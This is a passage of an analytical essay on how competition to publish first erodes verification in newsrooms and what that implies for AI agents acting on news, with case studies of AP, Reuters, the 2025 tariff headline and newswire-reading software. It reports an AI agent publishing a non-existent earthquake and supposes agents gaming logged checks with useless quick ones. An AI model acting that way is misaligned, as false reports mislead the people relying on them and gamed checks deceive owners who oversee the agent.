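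A competitor reduces research in the first and last rows. In the first, readers know nothing about timing, so coming second proves nothing. In the last, they can see the research period itself, so an outlet can prove what it can do without a rival. Pant and Trombetta consider both extremes unrealistic for news, but the last row shows that making the work visible increases checking more than adding a competitor does.

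Better tips can leave the audience worse off. When tips improve, readers give more of the credit for a correct story to the tip and less to the outlet's ability. Research then does less for an outlet's reputation, so outlets do less of it. Urgent readers, who must decide as soon as news breaks, still benefit from the better tips. Patient readers lose, and if they are a large enough share of the audience, its total welfare falls. Their loss depends on the strong assumption that they act only when one outlet publishes after the other, because two simultaneous reports don't show whether anybody did the research, and a wrong decision harms them more than three times as much as a right one helps.

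The model also covers a source who wants a rumour published quickly. When the scoop value is high, the source should give the rumour to both outlets and let them race. When it is low, the source may do better to tell only one, since two competitors might check the rumour to impress their readers.

### Why the models disagree

The two models differ most in what readers can infer from a late report. Pant and Trombetta mostly rule out an outlet waiting and then publishing its tip unchecked, so in their model a late report proves that the outlet checked. In Shahanaghi's model, readers trust a late report more than an early one, but they can never be sure of it because a firm can fake a report at any time.

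Reputation also works differently in the two models. Pant and Trombetta's outlets vary in ability and want readers to notice. Shahanaghi's firms are identical in the main model, so they have no ability to signal and worry only about the penalty for an error. Research in Pant and Trombetta's model also takes a fixed time and always succeeds, whereas Shahanaghi's firms may never find confirmation and may lose the race at any moment while they look for it.

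Andreottola and de Moragas agree with Shahanaghi in *Scandals, Media Competition and Political Accountability*. In their model, each outlet becomes more likely to publish a corruption story without checking it as the number of competitors grows. Pant and Trombetta point to an exception in a 2025 paper, where going from one outlet to two increases checking because a monopolist is sure of the whole market and has no reason to check at all.

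All of these economists expect competition to do harm when the prize for speed is large, as it almost certainly is in share trading and in alerts that move markets. The hopeful result applies better to slower work, such as an agent's monthly assessment of a company's suppliers, where a day's delay matters little and customers can compare several reports.

Competition between senders can also help a receiver when every report is true. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026), a sender can't lie about a changing situation, but it can report good news promptly and bad news rarely. A single sender reports just enough bad news to keep the receiver listening, leaving the receiver no better off than if it had ignored the updates. An opposing sender that wants the bad news known can make the receiver better off if it chooses to report as often as it can. An agent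 that relies on one company's status feed could face the same problem, and checking whether each update is true would not reveal it.

### From news firms to AI agents

These economists wrote about news firms, so we can only infer what their models imply for AI agents. AI Digest's *Compete to report on breaking news before it breaks* offers a little direct evidence of agents in a race. It describes a group of agents that spent five days in February 2026 trying to publish news before the major outlets did. One of them, running on GPT-5.2, reported a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in the Philippines that never happened. Other agents looked up the event number and found no such earthquake in the US Geological Survey's feed. Another agent complained that it kept losing stories "to faster publishers". An AI model wrote this account, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, and it doesn't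 establish that the race caused the mistake. But looking up an event number takes seconds, so the first agent could have checked with almost no delay.

#### Who sees whether a check was made

An agent's owner can often see whether the agent checked a report before acting on it, because the agent's software can record every search it makes and every page it opens. The owner could then penalize an unchecked action even if the report turned out to be true. The newspaper readers in Shahanaghi's paper can't do this, because they can't see whether a journalist confirmed a story. People other than the owner can't see whether an agent checked, either. Staufer and colleagues found that developers often disclose little about safety, and an individual agent's logs are probably even harder to obtain. A log also shows only that a check took place, so if owners rewarded agents for logged checks, some agents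 might learn to run quick and useless ones.

A trading agent may have no audience whose trust matters. A seller who checked the news gets the same price as one who didn't, so the reward is k instead of kα. That probably makes the race worse. Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 12, the report is 80% likely to be true, and one trader acts at once. A second trader who waits gets nothing, because the first has already taken the reward. A second trader who also acts at once splits the reward and earns 1.6 on average (5 × 0.8 − 12 × 0.2). Both therefore always act at once. News firms in the same position wait at least some of the time, because readers would otherwise stop believing them.

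#### Who bears the loss

In Shahanaghi's model, the penalty falls on the firm that made the error, but others usually bear some of the harm. Pant and Trombetta recall that Bloomberg wrongly reported in September 2008 that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy, and that the airline's shares fell 75% before the correction. Shareholders who sold in the meantime lost money through no fault of their own.

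How much of the loss an agent's owner bears depends on the agent's job. A trading agent's owner bears the loss on the agent's own trades, but not the losses of people who sell because the price has dropped. If an agent publishes news, its subscribers may bear most of the harm. In network defense, a false alarm mainly harms the organization the agent protects, so the owner's interest in checking is closer to everybody's. In the example at the start of this section, the owner would choose to check only if responsible for at least 36 of the 60.

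The company that builds an agent may bear none of the loss from the agent's mistakes, unless a contract or a court makes it pay. If customers choose trading agents by reaction speed, the company could profit from setting a low action threshold while its customers bear the losses.

A penalty also depends on somebody tracing the error. If that happens only half the time, a penalty of 12 averages 6, which is less than a reward of 10. Even a firm without rivals would then fake, and its credibility would fall to 0.6. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day may cause many losses that nobody ever connects to a false report.

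#### Whether the confirmations are independent

Shahanaghi assumes each firm finds its own confirmation. Two agents built on the same language model may run the same search, open the same page and misread it in the same way. The second agent's report would then add much less evidence than it does in the copycat calculation. An agent that applied the formula without allowing for this would become too confident too quickly. Agents can also read and repeat one another within seconds, which leaves less time for anyone to notice that they all relied on the same page.

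#### Whether a rule can be published and inspected

AI agents may differ most from newsrooms in how credibly their owners can commit to checking information before acting on it. An editor can promise never to publish an unconfirmed report, but readers can't see whether the editor keeps that promise. An agent's owner can put a check in ordinary software between the model and the action, so that no order or alert goes out until the check finishes. An outside auditor could read that software and compare it with the agent's logs. This would come close to the commitment that makes Shahanaghi's monopolist honest, and customers who value accuracy might pay more for it.

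A written instruction to the model would be much weaker, since the small models in Moon's tests barely responded to the threshold they were given. The auditor would also need to know that the software in use is the software inspected, since an owner could switch off the check whenever a rival seemed close.

Even a perfect commitment to checking may not benefit an owner who makes it alone. Shahanaghi proves the result about commitment only for a monopolist. In the table of two owners, an agent bound to check earns 1.1 against a rival that acts at once, while an agent free to skip the check earns 1.6. If the owners could inspect each other's rules, each could set its agent to check only if the other's agent did the same, and both would then earn 3.5. This inspection would have to cover every serious competitor, because a single fast outsider could bring back the race.

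If an owner published the full rule, a rival would learn how long it has to act first, and anyone planting a false report would learn what evidence the agent accepts. The owner could reduce both risks by announcing that a blocking check exists and letting an auditor confirm how strict it is, without revealing which sources the check uses or how long it takes.

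## What newsrooms require before an alert, and how the check fails

News organizations have long published the kind of rules that an agent's owner could publish. Their editors have to apply these rules to one-line alerts, which have room for a claim and its source but few caveats.

### What the written rules require

The strictest rules concern anonymous sources, because readers can't judge whether to believe them. The table compares Reuters' *Standards & Values* with the Associated Press (AP) statement of news values for its staff (2024).

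| | Reuters | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| How many sources | Two or more are better than one | More than one if the sources are anonymous |
| When one anonymous source is enough | In exceptional cases, if a trusted source with direct knowledge gives credible information | In rare cases, if an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question |
| Who else must know the source's name | A supervisor who asks on legitimate editorial grounds | A news manager, in every case |
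| Who must approve | A special authorization procedure covers stories with a single source | The manager, before the material reaches the editing desk |
| What readers should learn | As much as possible about the source, and what Reuters doesn't know | Why the source is anonymous, and a description that shows why the source is credible |

In the second row, Reuters' exception depends mainly on who the source is and how the source knows, while AP's also depends on how much detail the source can give. A one-sentence tip from a trusted official might meet Reuters' test but should fail AP's.

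Two sources are of little use if one got the story from the other. AP's basic rule calls only for more than one source, as it did in an earlier edition (Associated Press, 2006). In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the agency's standards editor calls for more than one independent source.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) sets out twenty principles of sourcing in a separate document. It expects journalists to apply them with common sense, and its chief editor's department is on call day and night to make final decisions. According to JTI (2024), a certification scheme for news outlets, AFP also tells the public why a source is anonymous. AFP wants two independent sources for the central claim of a fact-check (*How we work*). A fact-checker has more time than an editor with an alert to send, because the claim being checked is already in circulation.

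The BBC often receives alerts from news agencies, so its editors are in much the same position as an AI agent that reads a news feed. BBC newsroom guidance from the 2000s allowed editors to use a single source for breaking news if they clearly named the source and said the report was unconfirmed. Writing "reportedly" was not enough. The BBC's *News Online Guidance*, from the same decade, allowed website staff to use a report from a single agency only with great care and clear attribution.

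An agent that trades can't attach a caveat to a sell order, but it could sell fewer shares, which would limit the loss if the report proved false.

Written newsroom standards also put accuracy above speed. Reuters (2012) told its journalists that their job was to be first but "above all" to be right, and its current standards include the advice that "it's better to be late than wrong". An earlier edition of the BBC's guidelines stated that "accuracy is more important than speed", according to *New BBC Editorial Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm CMS. None of these statements specifies how long an editor should wait. AP's rule is closer to an instruction. Its staff should hold a story with anonymous sources while they try to reach more people.

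Reuters makes one exception for speed. Its journalists may report a rumour before confirming or disproving it if the rumour is moving a market very fast and violently, because clients need to know why prices are changing.

Some people doubt that newsrooms keep putting accuracy before speed under commercial pressure. The Baron's *Accuracy first, speed second* (2014), a comment on a website that follows Reuters, complained that the company's public statements had for years listed speed before accuracy. Word order in such statements is weak evidence of what editors do, but Reuters does set its journalists speed targets measured in seconds.

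### The parts of a check

The check before an alert has several parts, and an editor can complete one without doing the others. NPR, the American public radio network, describes an example from its own reporting in its handbook. In January 2011 it reported that Gabrielle Giffords, a member of Congress, had died after a gunman shot her in Arizona, but she survived.

NPR had more than one source, but its journalists didn't find out whether those sources had all heard the news from the same person. One source was another member of Congress, who was in Washington and had only heard that Giffords was dead. Nobody asked whether he was in a position to know. As a result, NPR couldn't tell whether it had independent confirmation. It also didn't wait for Giffords's family or officials with direct knowledge, who could have corrected the report at once.

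Two parts of the check take place inside the newsroom. A second person approves the alert, and somebody chooses wording that states what the agency doesn't know. Unlike the other parts, approval may add no evidence. An editor can learn more about whether the report is true by phoning the hospital. Just reading the draft and agreeing doesn't change the odds that it is true, although the editor may still notice a missing step.

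A newsroom can also rely on a source's record instead of checking a new claim. Reuters once repeated a false report by the British broadcaster Sky that Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, the man convicted of the Lockerbie bombing, had died. In *Former employees raise concerns about Reuters' speed over accuracy slip-ups*, the Reuters editor Sean Maguire explains that Sky had been a good source on the story, and that Reuters reported the mistake very quickly once it was clear. A former Reuters journalist replied that in his day he "would have been shot" for that excuse. Sky's record was a reason to consider the report fairly likely at first, but Reuters couldn't tell from that record how Sky had learned of the supposed death.

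Under Reuters' standards, journalists should also try to disprove a story, not only prove it, and look further if it sounds wrong. This check needs no source. Colonel Ward did it in 1918 when he worked out that the German delegates could hardly have arrived in time to sign anything.

### Nine minutes on 15 November 2022

At 3:40 p.m. local time, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Russia had been firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine's energy system that day. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it could have drawn the alliance into the war. The Polish government said nothing in public until after midnight, according to Sierakowski (2022).

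Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* uses Slack messages to reconstruct what happened inside AP. The times below are US Eastern, six hours behind Poland.

At 1:32 pm, almost four hours after the explosion, the national security reporter James LaPorta wrote that a senior US intelligence source had told him that Russian missiles had crossed into Moldova and Poland. He described the source as an "official (vetted by Ron Nixon)". Nixon, the vice president in charge of news and investigations, had approved using this source before, but he didn't know about this tip.

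The check on origin failed here, since the published messages don't show how the official knew. The official could have learned it from radar, the Polish army or a colleague. The approval also began to fail, because LaPorta's colleagues could take "vetted" to mean either that a manager knew who the source was or that a manager had approved this information for use.

Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, immediately asked whether AP could send an alert or needed confirmation "from another source and/or Poland", according to the *Washington Post*, as quoted by IMI, a Ukrainian media institute. Leff was asking about both independent confirmation and a call to the party concerned. LaPorta answered that the decision was above his pay grade. When Leff asked him to write a story, he replied that he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew. Semafor found no sign that anybody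 then looked for a second source. AP's exception for a single source didn't apply, because it requires a great deal of detail and LaPorta had none to give.

A second editor said she "would vote" to publish, and added, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this." The editors did not ask whether the source was in a position to know, and relied on the official's job instead. A senior intelligence official is well placed to know what the American government believes, but may not know, a few hours after an explosion in a Polish village, who fired the missile.

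Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, decided to publish, believing that Nixon had vetted the source. The alert went out at 1:41 pm. AP did get a second person's approval, but Nixon had not given approval for this story. The wording of the 2024 rule would still allow this mistake, because editors can use anonymous material once they are "assured" that a manager has vetted it, even if they don't hear that from the manager.

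The last part of the check was the wording of the alert, which named Russia as the owner of the missiles and cited a senior US intelligence official. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, AP also noted that the Polish government had not confirmed the information. This came close to following the BBC's guidance, but it didn't tell readers which part of the claim was in doubt. AP also broke its own rule by not giving a reason for the official's anonymity until later.

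Thousands of news outlets received the alert, and some, including Reuters, repeated it, citing AP. AP updated its story several times during the day. Shortly after midnight, more than ten hours after the alert, it warned newsrooms that three US officials had given a new assessment that contradicted the original report. That afternoon it took the story down and published a correction saying that the missiles were Russian-made and that Ukraine had most likely fired them in defense against a Russian attack.

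### Whether a second source would have helped

AP broke its two-source rule, but following the rule might not have prevented the error. Semafor suggests that the tip may have been a fair account of what senior officials thought in the first minutes, so a second official in Washington could easily have said the same thing. Within minutes of AP's alert, Fox News cited a "senior U.S. official" in reporting that a Russian missile fired from somewhere near Ukraine had hit Poland. If AP had counted that official as a second source, it would have followed its rule and still sent a false alert.

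A call to Warsaw might also have brought no answer, since the government was silent. The foreign ministry's statement that night correctly described the missile as Russian-produced, but that didn't show who had fired it.

A narrower alert would have been safer. AP's alert made at least two claims: that a missile had landed in Poland and killed two people, and that Russia had fired it. Only the second was false, and only the second depended on the intelligence official, since Polish media had already reported the strike. AP could have truthfully reported the deaths and added that nobody had established who fired the missile. It would probably still have been the first news organization outside Poland to report the strike.

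An AI agent could divide a report in the same way and identify which part its action depends on. A fund's agent that sells shares because NATO might go to war has to confirm who fired the missile, while an agent that reroutes a delivery van around Przewodów only has to confirm that there was an explosion.

### Two accounts of who was at fault

AP suspended LaPorta two days after the alert and dismissed him the following Monday. *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022), AP's own report, cites people at the agency who said it held LaPorta mainly responsible. They pointed to his statement that Nixon had vetted the source. AP requires vetting for each use of a source, so Nixon's earlier approvals didn't count. A spokesperson said the agency doesn't base such decisions on "isolated incidents". This implied earlier problems, but the spokesperson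 gave no examples.

Semafor's account is more favourable to LaPorta, describing honest mistakes, confusion and the lack of a clear process. LaPorta never wrote that Nixon had approved this story, he left the decision to others, and he made clear that he knew nothing more. The spokesperson first said AP didn't expect to discipline the editors. The next day, according to Bauder, the company said it had taken other disciplinary action but gave no details.

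The two accounts agree on most of the facts. LaPorta's phrase was misleading whether or not he meant it to be, and under AP's rules he should have gone to a manager before posting the tip. But an editor decided to publish without a second source, and everyone in the chat could see the question about one. Whatever AP knew about LaPorta's earlier work, dismissing him could correct only his own mistakes.

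AP's standards editor, John Daniszewski, wrote in a note to staff that the rules were straightforward but could "become muddled" when a reporter puts anonymous material directly into a Slack channel with the people assembling a story. When a tip goes to a manager first, the editors receive it with one clear decision. In AP's chat, the tip, the source's credentials and the debate about publishing arrived together, and no one was responsible for saying that the check was finished.

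AP said it was reviewing its rules on anonymous sources. It does not appear to have published the result, and its 2024 statement has the same two-source rule and exception that Daniszewski described in 2022. AFP has been more open about the link between an error and its rules. Its global news director, Michèle Léridon, said in iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Guidelines for Agence France-Presse* that work on the agency's standards began after it published a false story that harmed the newsroom, its clients and the public.

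A group of AI agents could easily repeat the confusion over "vetted". Suppose one agent collects reports, marks some as verified and passes them to a trading agent. If the mark means only that the report came from an approved website, the trading agent may treat a reliable publisher's mistake as a confirmed fact. To prevent this, the mark would have to include the exact claim, how the first agent checked it, and when.

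### Alerts that AI proposes

Much of the work on a financial news desk is simpler than the Polish case. A company publishes its results, and the agency has to pick out the important figures before its rivals do. Roush (2026) quotes Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi, who wrote in an article that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost traders significant sums.

Reuters built a tool called Fact Genie to help journalists send alerts based on press releases. *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025) is a conversation in which Reuters staff explain how it works. Software first filters about 100,000 press releases a day, removing those with no news value. A language model reads the rest and proposes alerts, which a journalist reviews and cross-checks before deciding whether to publish. Reuters aims to send the main alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a release. According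 to Chris Peters, who runs the speed desk, the tool scans a whole document in under five seconds, and the first alert often goes out within six.

These times leave little room for review. If the scan takes nearly all of the five seconds, the journalist has about one second to read the proposed line and approve it. Another member of the team said the model in use at the time took ten seconds to generate alerts, so alerts may take six seconds only in the better cases. Roush's more recent figure is six to eight seconds for some financial alerts.

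When a journalist clicks to approve an alert, the tool highlights the matching passage in the press release, according to the *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies from the software vendor ZenML. This makes such a quick review more plausible, because the journalist can compare two short pieces of text without searching a long document.

Comparing an alert with the press release behind it is a reasonable check if the release is genuine. The rest of the check is already done, because the company is the origin of the claim, knows its own profits, and is the party concerned. It remains only to check that the alert matches the release and is the right line to send. But the comparison doesn't show that the release is genuine. An alert based on the fake Emulex release of 2000 would have matched it perfectly. Reuters' standards warn journalists to consider whether a source is an impostor,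 but nobody can do much about that in one second, so the agency would need to have confirmed beforehand that the feed really comes from the company.

Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, said in March 2026 that nothing goes out until a person has checked that it is correct. She also said that AI tools are very good at routine work but have "real trouble prioritising" and no news judgment (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*). By then, Reuters was also using AI to draft some "urgents", which are first reports of up to three paragraphs. PA Media, a British agency, refuses to put any AI-generated text on its newswire. Its editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, said the agency wouldn't even let AI skim and summarize a set of press releases.

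The time saved depends on who does the checking. Reuters' most senior journalists could already match Fact Genie's speed on some tasks, while junior staff became much faster with it. Reuters also noticed that a tool that writes synopses made junior editors faster but senior editors slower, because the senior editors analysed the AI's choices and reread the original text. The people who gained the most time may therefore have been those who checked the least, or those least likely to notice an error. Reuters gave no accuracy figures for either group, so the senior editors' extra reading may have found very little.

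Mahesh Ramachandran, Reuters' chief technology officer, writes that "a fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one" (Ramachandran, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*). He says the tool has misjudged what was newsworthy and that journalists could explain why, but he doesn't say how often this happened. Reuters staff told Gupta that they monitor the models' accuracy daily, but the company does not appear to have published the results or the share of proposed alerts that journalists reject.

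Bloomberg has disclosed slightly more, though about a different product. In January 2025 it began placing short AI-written summaries above its articles, and it then had to correct a number of them, according to *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections* in Communications of the ACM. The model was summarizing finished articles, so it probably introduced some of the mistakes itself. Bloomberg says 99% of the summaries meet its editorial standards, according to AI CERTs' *Generative AI Accelerates Financial Analysis Workflows*, which adds that outside specialists question the method behind the figure. Bloomberg also said its journalists have full control over whether a summary appears, before and after publication. Status, a media newsletter, reported that journalists inside Bloomberg disagreed.

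Reuters publishes around 100,000 business alerts a month, so even a 99% success rate would leave 1,000 wrong alerts. The real error rate may be far lower, but counting corrections wouldn't reveal it, because newsrooms correct only some of their mistakes. A better test would be to add a few deliberately wrong proposed alerts to the review queue, block them from publication, and count how many the journalists approve. This would also show whether a one-second review catches errors. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* found that almost every newsroom in its study still relied on human oversight as the main protection against AI errors, and that much of the extra work fell on editors who were already overstretched.

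## How copies and price moves pass for confirmation

Editors often can't tell whether a second source got the story from the first. This is harder for an agent that counts matching headlines, because copies of a report can reach it long before anyone confirms the original.

### Why ten reports can count as one

In the earlier example with L at 600, acting after two independent checks was worth 3.13. Suppose the second check only repeats the first, perhaps because the agent looks at two websites and one takes its stories from the other. The second check then passes every report that the first one passed, including the false ones. The chance that the report is false and the agent acts stays at 0.02, when an independent check would have cut it to 0.002. The expected value is

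0.76 × 6 − 0.02 × 600 = −7.44

This is worse than the −5.92 from acting after a single check, because the agent has waited another minute and learned nothing. It is also unaware of its error, and puts the odds in favour of the report at 361 to 1, well above the 100 to 1 it needs, when they are really 38 to 1.

A website that copies everything from another site will repeat a false story as readily as a true one, so its copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the story is true. If one confirmation multiplies those odds by 9.5, ten independent confirmations would multiply them by about six billion, but one confirmation and nine copies of it multiply them by only 9.5.

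An agent will often be unsure whether the second report is a copy. The table shows the value of acting after both reports for different probabilities that the second is a copy.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Expected value, L = 20 | Expected value, L = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.29 | 3.13 |
| 10% | 4.28 | 2.07 |
| 30% | 4.25 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 4.23 | −2.15 |
| 100% | 4.16 | −7.44 |

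When L is 20, copying hardly matters, because the first check has already caught most false reports. When L is 600, the agent should ignore the report if the chance of copying is above about 30%.

Some copiers think before they repeat a story, so their copies are some evidence that it is true. If an editor would repeat 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, the editor's copy multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.5. That would raise the odds from 38 to 57, which is still too low to act on when L is 600.

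### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from most of the world, and share prices fell for several days. On the morning of 7 April, a false headline stated that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Most times in the table come from Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, and NBC News.

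| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Hassett about a 90-day pause, and Hassett says the president will decide | Hassett himself |
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb | Unclear |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small account on X, posts the headline | Trading desks, according to the account |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers, posts it | Another account's post and the rise in prices |
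| About 10:14 | CNBC's presenters mention the claim, and a banner soon repeats it | CNBC has not said |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim | CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news" | The press secretary |
| By 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it | The White House |

Accounts of the morning differ on some details. The New European's *Was Trump's market carnage the plan all along* describes a small rally that began at about 9:45 and had sped up by 10:09. The Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) puts the official denial after 20 minutes of confusion, while Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, puts it an hour after the Walter Bloomberg post. The table fits the shorter delay much better.

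NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* cites market data showing a swing of $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports an 8% swing in about half an hour. The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then fell back to a loss of 629.

Prices had been rising for about five minutes when CNBC first mentioned the claim, and the ten-minute period covered by NPR's figure ended before Reuters published anything. So neither organization can have started the rally, although both may have prolonged it by making the headline look confirmed.

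No outlet in the chain added any evidence. Reuters relied on CNBC, and CNBC's banner used the same wording as the Walter Bloomberg post, according to the Daily Dot (2025). When NBC News asked the person behind Hammer Capital for a source, the person cited a Reuters headline from 10:20, nine minutes after the account's own post. 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* describes how Benzinga, a financial news service, also carried the headline and later blamed posts on X. Shahanaghi's copycat effect predicts this kind of chain, but the firms in that model at least know that the first report may be a guess.

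### A price rise as a source

The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account explained the decision to post in a message to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* quotes. This person saw the headline on X at 10:09, found nothing on the main news wires, and traced it to a post by a trading firm. The message continued, "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable". (The earliest post that NBC News could find dates from 10:11, so either the time is slightly wrong or somebody has deleted an earlier post.)

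Searching the wires was a good check. News agencies compete by seconds on news like this, so when none of them had reported it after four minutes, that was strong evidence that Hassett hadn't said it, but the account gave more weight to the price.

But the price would have risen whether or not the headline was true. Suppose that share prices jump after 95% of true headlines like this one and after 90% of false ones that traders have seen and believed. The jump then multiplies the odds that the headline is true by only 1.06, raising a 50% probability to 51%. Someone who mistook the jump for an independent check as good as those in the example would raise it to 90%. If the failed search of the wires counted as one failed check, multiplying the odds by 1/18, the correct probability would have been below 6%, even after allowing for the jump.

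The account's reasoning has some merit, because prices can reflect real information that the public doesn't have yet. People who know something often trade on it early. If an official had told a fund about a planned pause, the fund's buying could have raised prices before any headline appeared. The market did start to climb two minutes before the first known post, but Hammer Capital later said that trading desks were already passing the headline around at 10:09. If so, the early buyers had read the same false headline as everybody else, and the rise showed only that they believed it.

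CNBC also started from the price move, a sudden rally that its presenters were trying to explain. One of them said on air that the network would try to find out where the claim came from. The network put up the banner moments later, before anyone had found the source. Reuters' exception for rumours that move markets would have covered a story about traders reacting to an unconfirmed headline. But the story Reuters published and then withdrew stated that Hassett had made the remark. TheWrap's *Reuters Retracts Bogus Report That Trump Was Considering Tariffs Pause* (2025) reproduces the withdrawal notice, in which Reuters names CNBC's headline as its source.

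The headline named a speaker who had given a television interview on this subject about 100 minutes earlier, so a better check was available throughout. Anyone who found the clip could have heard that he didn't say what the headline claimed. ForexLive, a market news site, warned at 10:14 that the headline was everywhere but its source was unclear.

### The pause that came two days later

On 9 April Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China, very close to what the false headline had described. This makes it more plausible that somebody in the White House was already considering a pause on 7 April. But Czopek searched and found no credible reports that the administration had publicly considered one by then.

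The later announcement vindicates investors who had their own reasons to expect a pause. It does little to vindicate those who repeated the headline, because the headline reported a remark Hassett hadn't made. They had no evidence for the remark, and Trump's change of course didn't provide any.

Whether an official made a statement and whether the policy will follow are separate questions for a trading agent. The White House's denial was good evidence that no official had made the statement but poor evidence about whether a pause was coming, so an agent that took "fake news" to mean no pause would have made a different mistake. An agent that bought on the headline and held its shares for two days may well have made money, and an owner who judged it only by that profit would wrongly conclude that it had checked the news well.

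### An old bankruptcy and a hacked account

The false report of United Airlines' bankruptcy in September 2008 began with a real *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002, when the airline did file for bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that on Sunday 7 September 2008 the old article apparently appeared in a list of most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The page had no clear date. Google's news software found the article there and, according to The Register (2008), gave it a current date.

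On Monday an employee of a financial research firm searched for recent bankruptcies, found the article and sent a summary to Bloomberg's subscription service at about 10:53. United's shares were trading at $11.85. They started to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at 11:07, when the price had recovered to about $8. Bloomberg carried the airline's denial at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 at around $11.25, but the shares ended the day down 11.2%.

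Carvalho and colleagues used the wider stock market, other airlines and the oil price to estimate what United's shares would have been worth without the false report. The shares did not return to that level until the seventh day. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest points that morning, and the effect on their prices also lasted.

The slow recovery is hard to explain, because by Monday afternoon anyone could read that the story was six years old. Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations, including a shortage of willing traders and that month's banking crisis, and found no support for any of them. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that part of us may keep acting as if a story were true even when we know it is false. That could have happened here, but share prices can't show what the sellers were thinking.

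The article also contained a clue to its age. It gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. A careful reader could have noticed the difference, and software could have compared the two prices almost instantly, but people who received only a headline could not have seen it.

The hacked Associated Press message of 23 April 2013 moved the whole market, but by much less and for a much shorter time. The twelve-word message falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the Dow Jones index lost 143 points, or about 1%, in two minutes and recovered fully within ten minutes of the message. Estimates of the temporary loss in market value range from $134 billion to $136.5 billion, the figure in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send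 market moving bogus message*.

| Case | Largest move | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | 76% fall in one company's shares | About 3 minutes for most of the fall | Most of it by early afternoon, the rest in about a week |
| Associated Press account, 2013 | 1% fall in the Dow | 2 to 3 minutes | 10 minutes after the message |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | 8% swing in the market | About 30 minutes, up and down | Most of the gain had gone within the same half hour |

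Traders and analysts disagreed about whether people or programs sold first in 2013. Some thought that prices fell too fast for people to have started the selling, and that any news-reading program would recognize the message's combination of "explosions", "White House" and "Obama". Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex thought that people sold first and that programs that follow the market then joined in. He says in Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) that high-speed traders did not react for 15 seconds, whereas a program that acts on text usually needs only milliseconds.

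If Hunsader was right, many of the programs that sold were reacting to other people's selling rather than to the message itself, much as the Walter Bloomberg account later reacted to other people's buying. Blocking unreliable text from such a program would not protect it from a false report, because the report can still move the price the program reacts to.

Adam Sussman, head of research at Tabb Group, doubted that professional investors had sold on the 2013 message, because they would first have looked for the same news from Bloomberg or Reuters. That check would have protected them if the other agencies had not reported the same news. In April 2025, it would have delayed the mistake until 10:20, when Reuters published its copy.

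### When software misreads the news

A single event can't show how much of a price move comes from software, because nobody can rerun the day without it. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) uses a natural experiment that comes close to such a rerun. It studies RavenPack, whose software reads every article on the Dow Jones newswire and sends trading firms a score about a third of a second later. The score covers how relevant the article is to each company it mentions and whether the news is good or bad.

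RavenPack improved its software several times after its launch in April 2009 and ran each new version on articles going back to 2004. The researchers could therefore find articles that the old version had labelled highly relevant to a company and the newest version had not. Traders had received a wrong label for these articles, whose content gave them little reason to trade.

In the first few seconds, share prices on average reacted to wrongly labelled articles much as they did to correctly labelled ones. After about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human reader needs, prices started to move back. Most of the reaction had reversed within two minutes.

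The wrongly labelled articles may have differed from others, so the researchers compared them with articles of the same type from before April 2009, when no trader was receiving these scores. The price in the first five seconds followed the article's tone more closely once RavenPack was on sale, which is good evidence that the scores caused the early reaction. The evidence for the reversal is weaker. The estimated reversal was about as large as the early reaction but was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such articles.

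The software also helped prices respond faster to important news. When it correctly labelled an important article, the share of the price change that took place in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher than when it missed one, a difference of about a tenth of the average. Traders also relied on the scores more in industries where they had recently been accurate. A one-standard-deviation improvement in recent accuracy nearly doubled the scores' effect on the price. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, but it means that the source's rare mistakes move the price more.

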